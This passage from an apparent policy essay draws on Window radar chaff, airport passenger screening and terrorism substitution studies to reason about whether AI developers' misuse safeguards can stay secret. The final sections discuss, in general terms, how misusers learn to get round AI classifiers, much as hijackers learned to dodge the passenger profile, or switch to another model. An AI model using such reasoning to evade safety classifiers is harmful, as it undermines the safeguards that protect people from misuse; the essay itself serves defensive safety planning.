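In October the British began disrupting the running commentary. German speakers in England imitated the controllers and broadcast false instructions, and some Lancasters carried equipment to jam the controllers' broadcasts. By then Window was one of several measures that Bomber Command had to keep renewing.

### What the secrecy gained and what the delay cost

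Britain held back Window, its radar chaff, to stop Germany from copying it. That reason was weak after October 1942, because British intelligence believed the Germans already understood how Window worked. When Germany used its own version, the chaff had little effect, partly because Germany had few bombers left to protect.

The secrecy did help Britain surprise the Germans. They had known for about nine months that such strips could blind radar, but on 24 July they evidently had no working replacement for close radar control. They learned more from actual raids than from knowing the principle, and they started improvising a replacement within three days of seeing Window in use.

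Waiting also let Britain use the surprise on larger raids with better navigation. Bomber Command had a daily average of 593 crews and aircraft ready for operations in February 1943 and 787 in August. But the delay also meant heavier losses among the crews. The 230 bombers in Portal's estimate would have carried up to about 1,600 men.

Portal's estimate is probably too high, because it depends on Window continuing to prevent a third of the losses for more than three months. The loss rate from July to November was only about 13% lower than in the Ruhr campaign. If Window had prevented 13% of the losses in spring, it would have saved about 90 bombers. That estimate is probably too low, since the later raids gave German fighters more time to attack. Even so, 90 is far more than the 16 bombers that Portal thought the Germans might have saved.

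### Searching every passenger

In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, published in 1978, William Landes counts hijackings and attempted hijackings of airliners.

| Period | US airliners | Per year | Elsewhere | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 to 1967 | 8 | 1.1 | 19 | 2.7 |
| 1968 to 1972 | 124 | 24.8 | 174 | 34.8 |
| 1973 to September 1976 | 11 | 2.9 | 56 | 14.9 |

From 5 January 1973, American airlines had to search every passenger and all hand luggage electronically for weapons. Only one hijacking took place that year. The authorities caught every hijacker from that day until at least 1976, whereas they had caught only 15% of the 1968 hijackers within a year.

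The order came after several partial measures. In 1970 the major airlines began searching passengers who matched a behavioural profile of about a dozen characteristics, and armed marshals started flying on selected routes. The airlines and the government tried to keep the profile secret, but some of the characteristics, such as paying cash and buying a one-way ticket, became public. A hijacker who knew this could buy a return ticket by cheque. Once the airlines searched everyone, looking like an ordinary traveller no longer helped him.

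A hijacker could still pretend to have a weapon, but Landes points out that the search made this threat less believable, because a real gun would have been hard to get through it.

### The treaty with Cuba and the end of a fad

On 15 February 1973, less than six weeks after the searches began, the United States and Cuba agreed that each would punish or extradite hijackers. Until 1971, most American hijackers had wanted to go to Cuba, so the treaty might explain much of the fall in hijackings.

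Landes estimated how many hijackings there would have been without the new measures. Using data up to the end of 1972, he worked out how hijackings had responded to the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He then forecast the years to 1976 on the assumption that there were no compulsory searches and that the chance of capture stayed at its 1972 level. The forecasts ranged from 52 to 71 hijackings, compared with the 11 that happened, so the new measures seem to have prevented between 41 and 60. (His summary gives the upper figure as 67, but his cost estimates fit 60.)

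In most versions of the calculation, about 55% of the reduction came from people the searches deterred or stopped before boarding. The rest came from the higher chance of capture during or after a hijacking. The treaty could have contributed to this higher chance, but the searches did too, by leaving hijackers unarmed. Only 25% of hijackers tried to reach Cuba in 1972, down from 96% in 1969, partly because people had learned how Cuba treated hijackers. If that share had stayed at 25%, the treaty would account for roughly a ninth of the hijackings prevented.

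Hijacking may also have been a fad that was ending anyway. Hijackings elsewhere fell by more than half, as the table shows. If American hijackings had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about 40 after 1972 instead of 11. By that comparison, the American measures prevented about 29 hijackings, fewer than Landes's lowest estimate. That figure may be too low, since better security probably caused some of the fall elsewhere.

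Landes tested the fad explanation by adding foreign hijackings to his calculations. The chance of capture in the United States still affected hijackings there but had no significant effect on hijackings abroad. This is what one would expect if the chance of capture deterred American hijackers, rather than changing at the same time as a worldwide fad.

Some hijackers had given up before the universal searches began in January 1973. Late in 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and disappeared. Seventeen others tried similar hijackings and all failed, and by the end of 1972 nobody was trying any more. The known failures of these attempts, along with a change to aircraft doors that made jumping more dangerous, can explain why they stopped.

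The searches added about $194 million to security costs from 1973 to 1976, in 1974 prices, or about 26 cents per passenger, without counting the time spent waiting. Landes puts the cost of preventing one hijacking at between $3.2 million and $9.3 million, depending partly on how much credit the treaty gets. On his figures, the searches were worth it if the average passenger would have considered being hijacked as bad as losing between $77,000 and $219,000.

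### Attacks that moved elsewhere

An airport search stops a terrorist group from hijacking an aircraft but leaves the group free to do something else. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) calls such measures defensive, because they make an attack more expensive or less likely to succeed. Offensive measures are attempts to capture or kill the attackers.

The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler expected terrorist groups to behave much as businesses do when prices change. Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that a group with limited resources will switch to a similar kind of attack when the kind it has been using becomes more expensive. Their work grew partly out of Landes's study.

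Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They combined two statistical methods. One predicts each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind, and the other looks for a change when a policy begins. With only two kinds of attack, the idea can be written as

$$K_t=a+bK_{t-1}+cH_{t-1}+dP_t+e_t$$

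where *K* is the number of kidnappings in a quarter, *H* is the number of hijackings, and *P* is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards. The last term, *e*, is whatever the model can't predict. If *d* is positive, kidnappings rose when the policy began by more than the earlier figures would suggest. The effect can also grow. If *d* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and hijackings stay constant, the policy adds one kidnapping in the first quarter and 1.5 in the second, and the increase eventually approaches two.

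*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but that there were more kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers held hostages inside a building. An earlier study by Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared metal detectors with three other American policies, including the bombing of Libya in 1986, and found that the detectors were the most successful. Together, the results suggest that a measure can work very well against its target and still shift some violence to other kinds of attack.

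Quarterly figures can't easily separate the effects of the airport searches from those of the treaty with Cuba, because both began in the first quarter of 1973. The treaty is a less likely cause of the increase in assassinations, but other political changes in the 1970s could have contributed. The study also has only 20 quarters of data from before the searches, which is a short record for estimating normal variation.

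Whether hijackers switched to other crimes also depended on their motives. A man who hijacked an aircraft to escape prosecution in the United States had little reason to turn to assassination when hijacking became impossible, but a group seeking publicity or the release of prisoners could kidnap someone instead. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) therefore analysed hijackings by motive and estimated how each new security measure changed the risk of another attempt.

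The number of attacks can also fall while the harm rises. Suppose searches prevent ten hijackings in which nobody would have died, but two assassinations take their place. There are then eight fewer attacks and two more deaths. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler saw something similar when buildings were protected and terrorists attacked people instead, which may have led to fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

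Later reviews broadly accept that airport screening reduces hijackings. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention methods, rates it "Promising". A summary from Public Safety Canada reaches the same conclusion but warns that terrorists may switch to other kinds of attack. It also finds almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. Even after hijackings had fallen, nineteen men passed through American airport screening in September 2001 and hijacked four aircraft.

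### Measures that can't stay secret

Window was unannounced but visible, since German controllers could see the false echoes. Airport searches were both announced and visible. Unlike these two measures, Fable 5's first restriction on AI development was silent, so the comparison is more useful for understanding advance notice than for understanding the effects of hiding a restriction altogether.

Secrecy also doesn't fully explain why the searches kept their effect better than Window did. The Germans could give up close radar control and still shoot down bombers, because their pilots could find them by eye, but a hijacker who left his gun at home no longer had the means to take over the aircraft. A surprise search would have had the same advantage as an announced one. If Britain had announced Window, the Germans would probably still have switched to searching by eye, only sooner.

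A hijacker couldn't give up the gun without defeating the purpose, just as the spammer in Hardt and colleagues' example couldn't drop the link. A classifier that looks for a suspicious phrase is like the old hijacker profile. One that looks for dangerous content in the answer is closer to the metal detector, though some people it stops will go to another model.

A safeguard that runs on millions of requests a day will also soon stop being a surprise. The Germans needed only a few raids to recognise Window and begin adapting, and misusers can send hundreds of requests on the first day. A developer that relies on surprise should plan to replace the safeguard within days or weeks, just as Bomber Command had to add new forms of jamming.

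Surprise is more useful for something a developer does rarely, such as closing all of a group's accounts on the same day. Before waiting to find every account, the developer should estimate how much harm each month of delay allows, as Portal eventually did. It should also check whether its plan is still secret.

Surprise is less useful for routine safeguards, and ordinary people benefit more from knowing about them. A traveller who expects a search can leave her pocketknife at home. If the airlines had installed the detectors without telling anyone, the detectors would have stopped many harmless people in the first week, and those people would have told everyone else.
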